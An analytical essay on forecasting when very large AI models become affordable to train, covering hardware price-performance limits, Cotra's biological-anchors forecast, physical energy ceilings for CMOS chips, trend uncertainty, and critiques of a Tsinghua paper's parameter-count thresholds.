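Matsuoka expects the cost per FLOP to fall by 25 percent a year if memory prices return to normal from 2028, and by only 10 percent a year if the memory shortage continues. At these rates, price-performance doubles every 2.4 years and every 6.6 years, respectively. With the compute of a frontier training run growing 2.5-fold a year, its cost rises from $1.5 billion in 2026 to $18 billion in 2030 in the first case and to $38 billion in the second.

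If price-performance doubled only every 6.6 years, the 10^26 model would be more than 300 years away under the proportional rule, though nobody expects the shortage to last that long. If the shortage lasted four years and price-performance then went back to doubling every 1.7 years, each target date would be about three years later. The delay would be shorter if prices also fell back after the shortage.

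Chip makers' profit margins can also change the price of compute, even if the technology stays the same. Suppose a chip costs $10,000 to make. At a gross margin of 50 percent it sells for $20,000, and at 75 percent it sells for $40,000. This increase would cancel a full doubling in price-performance until the margin fell again. A company that designs its own chips avoids paying this margin, but as Matsuoka points out, it still pays the high price of memory.

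Electricity prices matter much less. Energy makes up at most 6 percent of development costs for the models that Cottier and colleagues studied, so doubling its price would raise those costs by at most 6 percent, equivalent to about seven weeks of progress. The difficulty is getting enough power to one place and constructing the data centers. OpenAI's data centers had 0.2 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later, and a one-gigawatt site takes about two years to build. A developer may therefore have the money for a larger training run long before it has a data center that can hold the chips.

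### Cotra's forecast with separate terms

Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a draft report for the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, is the most thorough forecast that treats hardware prices and spending separately. It estimates when someone could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

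Cotra first estimated how much compute such a model would need, using biological comparisons such as the computation a human brain performs while growing up and the computation all animal brains performed during evolution. Cotra then forecast how much compute a developer could afford each year, based on the price of compute and the money available. A third trend, algorithmic progress, reduced the compute needed as researchers found better methods. The Tsinghua forecast has no equivalent trend because it fixes the number of parameters in advance.

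The report's budget follows a longer version of the two-phase example. Cotra expected the cost of the largest training run to double about every six months until it reached $1 billion in 2025, and then to reach $100 billion by 2040. Cotra based the second figure on the resources of technology companies. Microsoft and Alphabet each held more than $100 billion in cash at the end of 2019, and Cotra thought a company might spend hundreds of billions on a whole project, with part of that going to the final run. Growing from $1 billion to $100 billion in 15 years means doubling every 2.3 years, rounded to about two in the report. Spending would eventually reach 1 percent of the GDP of the largest national economy and stay at that share, growing with the economy at 3 percent a year.

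*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) compared Cotra's rates with predictions from a 2022 tournament. The participants included superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events.

| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time of compute per dollar | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
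| Doubling time of that cost afterwards | about 2 years, until 2040 | 8.4 years |
| Time for better methods to halve the compute needed | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

With Cotra's own inputs, the model gave a 46 percent chance that the necessary compute would be affordable by 2050. The superforecasters' figures reduced this to about 20 percent and moved the median date for transformative AI from 2050 to about 2090. The difference in spending growth had the largest effect.

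The superforecasters were too cautious. By 2023, Epoch's estimates of compute per dollar and of the cost of the largest run had already passed their predictions for 2024. On one team, five of the eight members had based their forecasts on faulty prices, many from an outdated Wikipedia article that left out Nvidia's AI chips.

Cotra's starting price was also too pessimistic. In 2022 Cotra concluded that a dollar bought nearly ten times as much compute in 2020 as the report had assumed. The report had used an older chip, a rental price two to three times what large companies paid, and a utilization rate of one third when developers were reaching about half. Cotra did not change the estimate that compute per dollar doubles every 2.5 years.

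A tenfold correction is about 3.3 doublings. In the report, falling prices, rising spending and better methods together add at least 1.2 doublings a year, so the correction brings the date forward by less than three years. Cotra moved the median from 2050 to 2040, mainly for other reasons. One was that AI able to automate AI research now seemed enough to transform the world, even if it couldn't yet do most other scientific work.

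In February 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reviewed the forecast using a comparison from John Crox's assessment, the year before, of a 2023 model by Tom Davidson that built on Cotra's. Both forecasts had been fairly accurate about spending and hardware prices, but they expected better methods to make training only about 1.3 times as efficient each year, compared with 3.0 times in Epoch's data.

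The forecasts expected compute and methods combined to grow 3.6-fold a year, compared with 10.7-fold in Epoch's figures. Measured in doublings, the error about methods accounts for roughly three quarters of the gap. When Crox put Epoch's numbers into Davidson's model, the model's median date moved from 2043 to 2030.

Cotra warned that algorithmic progress was the least researched part of the forecast. The estimate relied mostly on a study of image recognition, in which the compute needed to match a 2012 program halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can aim directly at a narrow benchmark but not at such a broad goal. Astral Codex Ten argues that this adjustment went in the wrong direction, because matching the 2012 program was an easy task that left little room for improvement, while methods for frontier AI were improving much faster.

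Spending has also grown faster than Cotra expected for the years after 2025. Her forecast of a doubling every two years means growth of about 41 percent a year, but in late 2026 OpenAI's total compute spending was still tripling and Anthropic's was quadrupling. If their training budgets are growing at similar rates, Cotra was right about the rapid growth up to 2025 but expected it to slow too soon.

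Critics disagree about how much credit the forecast deserves. Astral Codex Ten argues that the most plausible biological comparison is close to the average of them all, so removing the others barely changes the result. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors*, a response to that article, argues that the hard part was estimating how much compute transformative AI would need, and that Cotra got this seriously wrong. Nobody can settle this until transformative AI exists, but the other half of the forecast, how much compute developers can buy, can already be checked against their budgets and chip prices.

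## How long the doubling can continue

Budgets can't grow quickly for long, so most of the doublings in the Tsinghua forecast have to come from better hardware. Models with 10^18, 10^21 and 10^26 parameters require 19.9, 29.9 and 46.5 doublings in computing power under the proportional rule, and twice as many under the square-root rule. By comparison, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times between 1965 and 2004. Published estimates imply that today's kind of chip has 10 to 23 doublings in price-performance left, with a central estimate of 17.

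### How small transistors can get

Chip makers name each manufacturing generation after a length, such as 3 nanometers, but the names no longer match any dimension on the chip. A more useful measure is the gate pitch, the distance from one transistor's gate (the part that switches the current on and off) to the next. In the 3-nanometer generation it is about 48 nanometers. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites an industry forecast, the 2022 International Roadmap for Devices and Systems, in which the gate pitch falls only to 38 nanometers by 2037. If transistors shrank by the same proportion in the other direction, 1.6 times as many would fit in the same area, which is less than one doubling in 15 years.

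Imec, a Belgian research center that works with the leading chip makers, set out similar expectations in a 2026 roadmap that runs to 2038. Tom's Hardware reports that the gate pitch in the roadmap stays at 42 nanometers for several generations. Further gains in density come mostly from packing circuits more tightly and stacking transistors.

Constantin gives two reasons why transistors can't keep shrinking. A very small transistor takes so little energy to switch that random thermal motion can flip it. One 2015 estimate put the shortest workable gate at 4 to 5 nanometers, which Constantin expected manufacturers to reach by 2030. Materials other than silicon might allow shorter gates. The other reason is that manufacturers print circuits with ultraviolet light, which can't produce features much smaller than its wavelength. X-rays have a shorter wavelength, but they knock loose electrons that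 blur the pattern.

Engineers have predicted the end of shrinking too early. *Roadmap Says CMOS Ends ~2024* (Merritt, 2017) reported a forecast that traditional shrinking would end by about 2024. Manufacturers still plan to shrink the gate pitch a little after that date, but the prediction that the industry would turn to stacking was correct.

### The least energy an operation can take

Stacking gets around the limit on transistor size, but every operation still turns some energy into heat. Ho and colleagues estimated the minimum energy an operation could use with CMOS, the technology behind nearly all of today's chips.

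The argument starts from Landauer's principle, which is that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature, that is about 3 × 10^-21 joules. A practical transistor needs at least ten times as much energy, or heat would flip it too often.

The next step is to count the transistors that switch during one operation. A minimal circuit for multiplying two 4-bit numbers has about 300 transistors, and roughly a tenth of them, or 30, switch at any one time. Real chips also need circuits to control the calculation, so the researchers allow for up to 3,000.

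Chips also use energy to charge the wires between transistors:

energy for wires = capacitance per meter × average wire length × number of wires × voltage²

Lowering the voltage saves the most energy, because the energy depends on the square of the voltage. But at room temperature, changing the current through a transistor tenfold takes at least 60 millivolts. At 36 millivolts, the theoretical minimum for a working transistor, a transistor would carry only about four times as much current when on as when off. Correcting the resulting errors would probably cancel the saving. Ho and colleagues therefore assume a voltage of at least 100 millivolts, compared with about 700 today.

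| Quantity | Assumed range at the limit |
|---|---|
| Energy per transistor switch | 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 joules |
| Transistors switched per operation | 30 to 3,000 |
| Wires charged per operation | 30 to 3,000 |
| Average wire length | 12.5 to 190 nanometers |
| Wire capacitance per meter | 2 × 10^-11 to 2 × 10^-10 farads |
| Voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 volts |

With the middle value of each range (on a logarithmic scale), the transistors and the wires each use about 5 × 10^-17 joules per operation, so one joule would power about 10^16 operations. The researchers drew many random combinations from the ranges and got an average of 4.7 × 10^15 operations per joule. This is lower because the total energy per operation is high whenever either the transistors or the wires use a lot. The researchers left out current that leaks through switched-off transistors, since newer designs have made it small.

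An H100 performs about 1.4 × 10^12 16-bit operations per joule. Ho and colleagues' limit is for 4-bit operations, so they divide it by 16 for the comparison, because multiplying 16-bit numbers takes about 16 times as much energy. That leaves room for a 207-fold improvement, or 7.7 doublings. The estimate of the limit has a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of five in either direction, so the number of doublings left could easily be anywhere from 5 to 10.

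Nvidia's chips have doubled their speed per watt about every 1.6 years. At that rate, starting from 2023, the H100's first full year on the market, they would use up 7.7 doublings by about 2035 and 10 by about 2039. The estimate is rough, since the number of transistors per operation alone varies by a factor of 100, but an error of that size would move the date by only about a decade.

### From energy to price

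The limit on energy efficiency also limits price-performance, because electricity costs money. Running an H100 at full power for five years costs about $3,000 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a tenth of the chip's $30,000 price. Even if the chip were free, computing would be only 11 times cheaper. If the chip were also 207 times as energy-efficient, the total improvement would be about 2,300-fold, or 11 doublings.

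*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how AI might affect the economy, makes more generous assumptions. It also starts from an H100, which performs about 3 × 10^22 FLOP a year, or roughly 10^18 FLOP per year per dollar of its price. For the ceiling, it assumes that electricity falls to 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, so a dollar buys 3.6 × 10^8 joules. At 5 × 10^15 operations per joule, that is enough for about 10^24 operations, or 10^23 FLOP per year per dollar over a ten-year working life.

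Going from 10^18 to the ceiling of 10^23 is a 100,000-fold improvement, or 16.6 doublings. But the starting figure is for 16-bit operations and the ceiling is for 4-bit ones. Using 16-bit operations for both lowers the ceiling by a factor of 16 and leaves 12.6 doublings. Epoch AI considers a ceiling anywhere from 10^21 to 10^25 plausible, and notes that some other bottleneck could stop progress sooner.

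Even 16.6 doublings are too few to reach any of the three targets at constant cost. Starting from 10^12, they allow a model with 10^17 parameters. The next table adds a thousandfold increase in spending, from $1 billion to $1 trillion, which provides ten more doublings.

| Ceiling (FLOP per year per dollar) | Hardware doublings left | Largest model, proportional rule | Largest model, square-root rule |
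|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 (low estimate) | 10.0 | 10^18 | 10^15 |
| 6 × 10^21 (central, 16-bit) | 12.6 | 6 × 10^18 | 2.5 × 10^15 |
| 10^23 (central, 4-bit) | 16.6 | 10^20 | 10^16 |
| 10^25 (high estimate) | 23.3 | 10^22 | 10^17 |

With the larger budget, the 10^18 model is possible in every row under the proportional rule but in no row under the square-root rule. The 10^21 model is possible only with the highest ceiling, and the 10^26 model is not possible in any row. At the central ceiling, training the 10^26 model would cost 10^18 dollars even under the proportional rule, about 10,000 times the world's annual economic output.

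Progress would also slow well before reaching the ceiling. *GATE* multiplies the growth rate of hardware efficiency by the fraction of doublings that remain, so growth is half as fast once half the doublings are used up. If price-performance would otherwise double every two years, it would double 10 times in 30 years instead of 15, and about 15 times in 70 years instead of 35. Ten doublings from hardware and ten from spending would be just enough for the 10^18 model, so it could still arrive in about 30 years even with this slowdown.

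That calculation assumes that research keeps up its pace, which becomes more expensive as the easier improvements run out. A constant doubling time therefore already depends on growing research budgets. With the model's default settings, research spending has to rise by about 46 percent with each doubling in hardware efficiency to maintain the same growth rate. Over 16.6 doublings, annual spending on hardware research would grow from $100 billion to about $56 trillion, roughly half of today's world output. The settings are uncertain by about a factor of ten, and *GATE* allows for AI making the economy much larger.

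*GATE* also sets a limit that doesn't depend on money, because computers could seriously affect the climate if they released more than about 1 percent as much heat as the Earth radiates into space. That is about 100 times the world's current energy use, and at the CMOS limit it would allow roughly 2 × 10^38 FLOP a year. Using all of the world's computing at that level, training the 10^18-parameter model on 20 tokens per parameter would take seven months, and the 10^21-parameter model would take 600,000 years. If the amount of text were fixed at 20 trillion tokens, as the proportional rule assumes, the 10^26-parameter model would still take 60 years.

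### What different hardware could change

These ceilings apply only to CMOS chips roughly like today's. Ho and colleagues exclude analog circuits, devices that compute with light or electron spin, chips that calculate inside their memory, and engineered nanomaterials such as carbon nanotubes. They also exclude reversible computing, in which circuits recover most of the energy from each switch instead of releasing it as heat.

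Reversible computing matters most in the long run, because Landauer's principle limits any machine that erases information. A machine that erased only 30 bits per operation, used the minimum energy to erase each bit, and used none for its wires would perform about 10^19 operations per joule, about 2,500 times the CMOS estimate. That adds 11 doublings to the 16.6 in *GATE*, for a total of 28, slightly too few to train the 10^21-parameter model at constant cost. Reaching 10^26 parameters would probably require machines that avoid most of the erasing.

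Constantin estimates that replacing transistors might make chips 5 to 1,000 times faster, but might also never work. IBM researchers have built an optical switch that is 1,000 times as fast as a transistor, but its light channels must be hundreds of nanometers wide, so far fewer switches fit on a chip. Memristors, components whose resistance depends on the charge that has passed through them, can be as small as 1 nanometer in the laboratory, but nobody has shown that they can replace transistors at scale.

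*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) puts the chance that a successor to the transistor will be in wide use by 2043 at less than 1 percent. It cites an imec executive who says that new designs usually take about 20 years to get from demonstration to manufacturing. Early transistors also sold while they were still expensive and unreliable, and the income paid for better ones. A new kind of switch, by contrast, would have to compete with mature silicon from the start.

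This argument is strong for 2043 but weaker for the Tsinghua dates, which run from 2055 to 2095, because a laboratory device of the 2030s would have time to reach the market before 2055. To train the 10^26 model at constant cost, though, that device would have to be a billion times better than the *GATE* ceiling.

### Whether progress is already slowing

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argue that chips are already improving more slowly. Sanders studied possible replacements for the transistor as a doctoral student and was working at OpenAI when their paper came out. They compare three generations of Nvidia's eight-GPU servers, with prices in 2023 dollars.

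| | V100 server (2017) | A100 server (2020) | H100 server (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per dollar | 0.9 million | 1.9 million | 1.8 million |
| FLOP/s per transistor | 5,900 | 12,000 | 25,000 |
| FLOP/s per dollar | 5.5 billion | 22 billion | 46 billion |

The table shows a slowdown in transistors per dollar but not in speed per dollar. Transistors per dollar doubled from the V100 to the A100 and then fell slightly with the H100. Speed per dollar roughly doubled each time, not counting the gain from skipping zeros, a shortcut the V100 didn't have. The table's speeds for the A100 and H100 include that gain, so they show speed per dollar rising fourfold and then twofold.

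Manufacturers' forecasts support the point about transistors. TSMC, which makes Nvidia's AI chips, had raised transistor density by 74 to 88 percent in each of three earlier generations. It forecast increases of 30 percent for a process due in 2023 and a little over 10 percent for its N2 process, due in 2025. Nvidia's chief executive said in 2022 that Moore's law had slowed from tenfold every five years to twofold. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that they picked such statements selectively and that Intel's chief executive was more optimistic. Both companies had something to gain from these claims, since Nvidia sells chip designs and Intel sells manufacturing.

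If speed per dollar kept growing at the 27 percent a year they measured, it would rise 38-fold in 15 years. They expected a 10- to 100-fold gain, mostly from better chip design.

Constantin sees more room for improvement. She estimates that stacking could increase transistor density tenfold by 2030 and perhaps tenfold again in the following decade. Special-purpose chips could provide up to another tenfold improvement. Figures from Ho and colleagues make that last number plausible. An H100 has about 148,000 transistors for each 16-bit operation it performs per clock cycle, while a bare 16-bit multiplier needs about 4,800. Even if only a third of the chip's transistors serve 16-bit arithmetic, that is still about ten times as many as the bare multiplier needs.

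Multiplying Constantin's highest figures, including the thousandfold gain from new switches, gives a factor of one million, exactly the growth needed for the smallest Tsinghua target. But the figures are for chip speed, not speed per dollar, and stacked transistors still cost money to make. Stacking also concentrates heat, which Constantin notes may already prevent memory makers from stacking more than 12 layers.

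Recent evidence from manufacturing mostly supports the pessimists. Wong, Koch and Chiang write in *Interconnects Beyond Copper, 1,000 CFETs, SK Hynix Next-Gen NAND, 2D Materials* (2026) that improvements in density, power consumption and chip cost have "slowed to a crawl", despite record demand and huge research efforts. TSMC's N2 process does bring some gains in energy use. Lammers reports that it works especially well below 0.6 volts and that the connections closest to the transistors are 55 percent more energy-efficient. These gains are in voltage and wiring, two of the main terms in the energy limit.

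*Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* says imec expects stacked transistors in the early 2030s. The height of a standard block of circuitry would fall from six wire widths in N2 to three, which would double the density if the wires stayed the same size. Intel's experiments suggest that stacking could shrink logic circuits by 30 to 50 percent. According to I-Connect007's *Intel Demonstrates Breakthroughs in Next-Generation Transistor Scaling for Future Nodes*, Intel had built stacked transistors by 2023 at a gate pitch of 60 nanometers, wider than the 48 nanometers already in production. Intel aimed to put a trillion transistors in one package by 2030. Going from the H100's 80 billion to a trillion would mean doubling every 2.2 years, but a package can contain many chips.

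Nvidia already relies on this kind of packaging. Del Sozzo and colleagues explain that the company's chips had grown close to the largest area a lithography machine can print at once, so it began joining two together. The B200 performs 2.3 times as many 16-bit operations per second as the H100. Each of its two chips is only about 14 percent faster than an H100, so nearly all the gain came from using twice as much silicon.

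Buyers still benefited, since performance per dollar more than doubled with the GB200, which uses the same generation of chips. Nvidia evidently had not raised its price in proportion to the amount of silicon. A company can hold its price down this way only while the price is well above what the chip costs to make.

The pessimists were right about transistors but underestimated price-performance, which has grown by roughly 40 percent a year instead of 27. Packaging and design did make up the difference, as the optimists expected, but the optimists overestimated how quickly chips would improve. Even Constantin's pessimistic scenario has chips becoming 100 times faster between 2022 and 2030, a doubling every 1.2 years, whereas 16-bit speed doubled every 1.7 years from the H100 to the B200. Over the next decade, price-performance looks more likely to double every two to three years than to stop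 improving suddenly. That would supply three to five of the doublings that the forecast needs.

### How far to trust a trend

Physical limits affect where growth stops, but even before then it may not follow the trend closely. The model that Farmer and Lafond use, a steady trend plus permanent yearly shocks, is known as a random walk with drift. It matched past forecast errors best when part of each shock carried over, so that each year's change included 0.63 times the previous year's shock. Calling that fraction θ, the expected squared error becomes:

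K² × [(1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²) × (τ + τ²/m) − 2θ] / (1 + θ²)

K is the typical yearly shock, τ is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend, as in the simpler formula without carry-over. Without the carry-over, the formula underestimates the squared errors by about half. The table applies the full formula to a forecast with an 18-month doubling time, using the 38-year record of transistor prices (K = 0.24, m = 37).

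| Years ahead | Typical error in the forecast size | Equivalent error in the date |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | factor of 3 | 2.5 years |
| 20 | factor of 6 | 4 years |
| 30 | factor of 11 | 5 years |
| 70 | factor of 110 | 10 years |

The result has about a two-in-three chance of falling within the typical error. For the 30-year forecast of 10^18, that means the largest trainable model would have between 10^17 and 10^19 parameters. For the 70-year forecast, the range is 10^24 to 10^28, and the 95 percent range is 10^22 to 10^30. Over 70 years, uncertainty about the trend itself contributes almost twice as much to the squared error as future shocks do.

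Computer memory prices have been more erratic, with a typical yearly shock of 0.38, and using them widens the margin on the 70-year forecast from 10 years to 16. The margin would be about 13 years if shocks were as small as those for transistors but the data covered only 18 years, as in the GPU record of Del Sozzo and colleagues.

Another forecasting method, Wright's law, ties falling costs to the total number of units ever made instead of to the passage of time. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that Wright's law predicts only slightly better than extending the trend over time, and that the two methods usually err in the same direction.

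Delays also seem more likely than early arrivals. Farmer and Lafond found some evidence that progress was slightly slower than predicted in forecasts more than 11 years ahead. They had also dropped 13 of their original 66 technologies, including nuclear power, because the records showed no statistically significant improvement. Their test therefore measures how well trends continue in technologies that have kept improving, and a forecaster can't know in advance which ones those will be.

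The random-walk model also has no ceiling, which hardly matters for the 30-year forecast. At constant cost and under the proportional rule, *GATE*'s central ceiling allows 10^17 parameters, at the lower edge of the likely range. But for the 70-year forecast, the random-walk model gives less than a one-in-10,000 chance that the largest trainable AI model will have 10^17 parameters or fewer, while the physical estimate rules out anything much larger without more spending or a different kind of hardware.

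## Whether the model size needed stays fixed

The date when the first model with 10^18 parameters will be trained predicts when an ability will appear only if that ability requires 10^18 parameters. Zhan and colleagues set their target sizes by extending a trend line until it reached a threshold, and had no theory of how large a model must be.

### Counting failed attempts

Their test, Survival Game, borrows from natural selection. A system keeps guessing until it finds the right answer, and its score is the number of wrong guesses. Questions it gets right the first time add nothing, so the score depends on the ones that are hard for it.

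What matters most is how quickly long runs of failures become rare. The researchers compare the probability of x failures with a power law:

P(x) ∝ x^−α

If the exponent α is 1, 100 failures are a tenth as likely as 10. If α is 2, they are a hundredth as likely, and if it is 3, a thousandth. The average number of failures is a sum of terms proportional to x × x^−α, where x is the number of failures, and is finite only if α is above 2. The variance, which measures how widely the counts spread, involves x² × x^−α and is finite only if α is above 3. A system with an exponent above 3 reaches what the paper calls the Autonomous Level, at which it can find answers without supervision and after a predictable number of failures. All three target sizes are estimates of the size at which language models would reach an exponent of 3.

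In practice the number of failures can't be infinite, because a language model chooses from a limited list of tokens. The paper treats a blind search through the whole list as infinite, since nobody would pay for it. The table shows what this simplification leaves out, assuming a list of 100,000 words in which the position of the right word follows a power law exactly.

| Exponent | Average position of the right word | Standard deviation |
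|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 242 | 2,800 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 250 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 2.9 |

The model improves greatly from the first row to the last, with no sudden jump at an exponent of 3. A model with an exponent of 2.9 would be almost as reliable as one with an exponent of 3.1.

### One reference answer

The researchers compared the models with a single human-written answer because checking every attempt at a mathematical proof would have been expensive. A language model gives each possible next word a score, and the researchers counted how many words scored higher than the one in the human answer. For longer answers, they gave the model the question and the first part of the human text, tested it on the next word, and repeated this at later points in the text.

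This shortcut makes the test easier because the model always continues from a correct beginning instead of building a whole solution. It also makes the test stricter, because acceptable alternatives count as failures. If the person wrote "hence" and the model ranked "so", "thus" and "therefore" higher, that counts as three failures. The paper argues that the exponent stays the same as long as the number of failures before the reference answer is proportional to the number before any correct answer, but notes that nobody has yet checked this.

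Some of the results suggest that the test measures something other than mathematical skill. The models did better on competition problems than on primary-school arithmetic, and the paper concludes that they "can hardly perform basic addition and subtraction". But the models had to answer the arithmetic questions without any working, while on the competition problems they were continuing a written solution, in which many words follow naturally from the ones before.

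### Extending the line

The researchers fitted the power law to failure counts between 10 and 100 to get an exponent for each model. The law matched almost perfectly in that range, but the distribution curved below 10 and the points scattered above 100. The researchers then plotted the exponent against model size, both on logarithmic scales, for Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters.

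Those models span a factor of 144 in size, or about two orders of magnitude. The line has to continue for another 7 orders of magnitude to reach 10^18 parameters, 10 to reach 10^21, and 15 to reach 10^26. The paper acknowledges that if the downward bend on several tasks continues, a straight line will seriously overestimate what larger models can do, which would make the required parameter counts even larger.

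The same data also suggest that the targets may be too large. When the researchers compared models from different developers, newer ones tended to do better. Qwen2.5 did best, and they chose it to represent the state of the art in early 2025. A family released two years later would probably start with better performance and reach the threshold at a smaller size.

Small differences like these have large effects because the line is nearly flat. If the 72-billion-parameter model has an exponent of 1.8 and the line reaches 3 at 10^18 parameters, each tenfold increase in size raises the exponent by only about 7 percent. The table shows how three modest changes would alter the target size and the date of reaching it, if model size doubles every 18 months.

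| Change | New target size | Effect on the date |
|---|---|---|
| Slope of the line 10 percent lower | 6 × 10^18 | 4 years later |
| Exponent 10 percent higher at every size | 5 × 10^16 | 7 years earlier |
| Threshold of 2.5 instead of 3 | 3 × 10^15 | 13 years earlier |

An error in the slope has a larger effect the further the trend is extended. A slope 10 percent lower would make the largest target about 50 times larger and delay it by eight years.

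### Mathematics in 2026

The paper puts mathematics, law and coding about 30 years away, and mathematics is the easiest of the three to check. AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (2026) reports that Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced perfect scores for their AI systems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. In October 2026, according to Retraction Watch, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematics problems. Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) describes another OpenAI proof, of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about how closely fast algorithms can approximate the best solution to a hard problem.

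None of these systems can have had close to 10^18 parameters, because holding a model of that size during training would take 83 million chips.

Zhan and colleagues could fairly answer that this doesn't refute their threshold. They measured how highly a model ranks one particular word, and a model might prove a difficult theorem after long reasoning while still ranking some words in a human proof very low. They also defined the Autonomous Level by reliability, and OpenAI's model made progress on only roughly 9 percent of the about 4,000 problems that Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) says it was given.

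The point about reliability is weaker than it looks, because the paper's tests used school and competition problems, while OpenAI's model was working on research problems. The point about ranking is much stronger, and the pretraining losses that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026 support it. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Jared Kaplan led the 2020 study of scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he explains that this loss doesn't depend on the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code.

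Lorica compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026). Their pretraining losses were about the same, but o3 scored 149 to GPT-4o's 127 on an index that combines many ability tests. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. The Chinese technology outlet Machine Heart (机器之心) gives more of the figures in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

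| Model | Pretraining loss (OpenAI's measure) | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Similarly, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had nearly identical losses, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140. These differences are large on an index where Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model, scores 179.

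Zhan and colleagues note that the usual training loss behaves much like the logarithm of their failure count. Two models with the same loss would therefore probably get similar results on their test, even if one could solve far harder problems. Loss can also fall faster without a matching speedup in ability. Radar Digital reports that METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, estimates that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as from 2022 to 2025. Progress on measures of ability didn't speed up nearly as much.

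So the reply preserves the threshold only by separating it from ability. If an exponent of 3 describes how well a model predicts human text, the 30-year figure is a forecast about text prediction, and people can't use it to judge when AI will be able to do mathematics. Yet the paper uses it that way when it describes models below the threshold as unable to find solutions reliably and needing human supervision.

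The paper also suggests why models advanced so quickly in mathematics and coding. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers and learns from the ones that succeed, which is practical only if it succeeds fairly often. The researchers explain the early success of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model trained this way, by noting that models were already approaching an exponent of 2 in these two subjects. That was enough for models to start improving through their own attempts, although the paper elsewhere associates this step with an exponent of 3.

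Researchers can now run the test more directly, because computer programs can check many mathematical proofs automatically. The test's original definition counts failures before *any* correct answer, so a model that proves a theorem on its first attempt has a failure count of zero, however oddly it words the proof.

### Measuring better methods

The fixed targets also leave out algorithmic progress. Zhan and colleagues assume breakthroughs in training, but only ones that would keep larger models on the straight line. They don't allow for methods that would raise the whole line.

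*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates how fast methods have improved. Most benchmarks soon become too easy to tell new models apart, so the researchers first built a measure of ability that works over many years, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They give each model a number for its ability and each benchmark a number for its difficulty, and a model should score 50 percent on a benchmark when the two are equal. Models that never took the same test can then be compared, because other models' results connect the tests they did take.

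The next step separates the effect of compute from the effect of better methods:

ability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the gain in ability from more compute, and b is the quality of the methods. Compute and methods usually improve together, which makes their effects hard to tell apart. Ho and colleagues therefore estimated k from three families of Meta's LLaMA models. Within each family, the models share methods and data but differ in compute. The average k was 0.168.

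Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To convert this into an equivalent reduction in compute, we divide it by k and take the exponential, which gives e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 5.9. Each year, reaching a given level of ability therefore took about a sixth as much compute as the year before.

The estimate is very uncertain because it relies on so few models. Each family has four, and the three families give quite different answers.

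| Family used to estimate k | k | Yearly fall in compute needed | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5-fold | 2 to 10 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4-fold | 1 to 10 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20-fold | 7 to 50 |

A lower k means extra compute helped less, so more of the progress must have come from better methods. The researchers are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but found no strong reason to leave it out. Their overall range runs from no improvement to 50-fold a year.

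The ability of the leading models rose by about 0.55 a year. On the central estimate, better methods account for a little over half of the rise and more compute for the rest.

Epoch AI's figure for pretraining alone is lower, at about threefold a year. The gap is probably due in part to reinforcement learning, whose gains show up in benchmark scores but not in a measure of pretraining. Those gains have been large. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index of ability grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. The speedup roughly coincided with the arrival of models trained to reason at length.

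What such figures measure is also disputed, because some methods help more in larger training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A mixture-of-experts design might save only 10 percent of the compute in a run of 10^20 FLOP but make a run of 10^25 FLOP four times as efficient. Researchers who tested it on small models would conclude that it hardly mattered. Those who compared leading models from different years would credit the whole fourfold gain to a better method, although most of it appeared only because training runs had grown.

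Davidson thinks this makes little difference to figures that AI companies produce for themselves, because the companies probably compare methods every few months, and the size of training runs changes little in that time. It could matter more for Ho and colleagues, whose data cover several years. They assume methods improve at the same rate at every scale, and say they lacked the data to test this.

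### Combining the two doubling times

Better hardware and better methods multiply each other, so their doublings add up, just as those of budgets and hardware do. Let T_hardware be the doubling time of price-performance, and let T_algorithms be the time in which better methods halve the compute needed. After t years, the combined improvement is:

2^(t/T_hardware) × 2^(t/T_algorithms) = 2^(t × (1/T_hardware + 1/T_algorithms))

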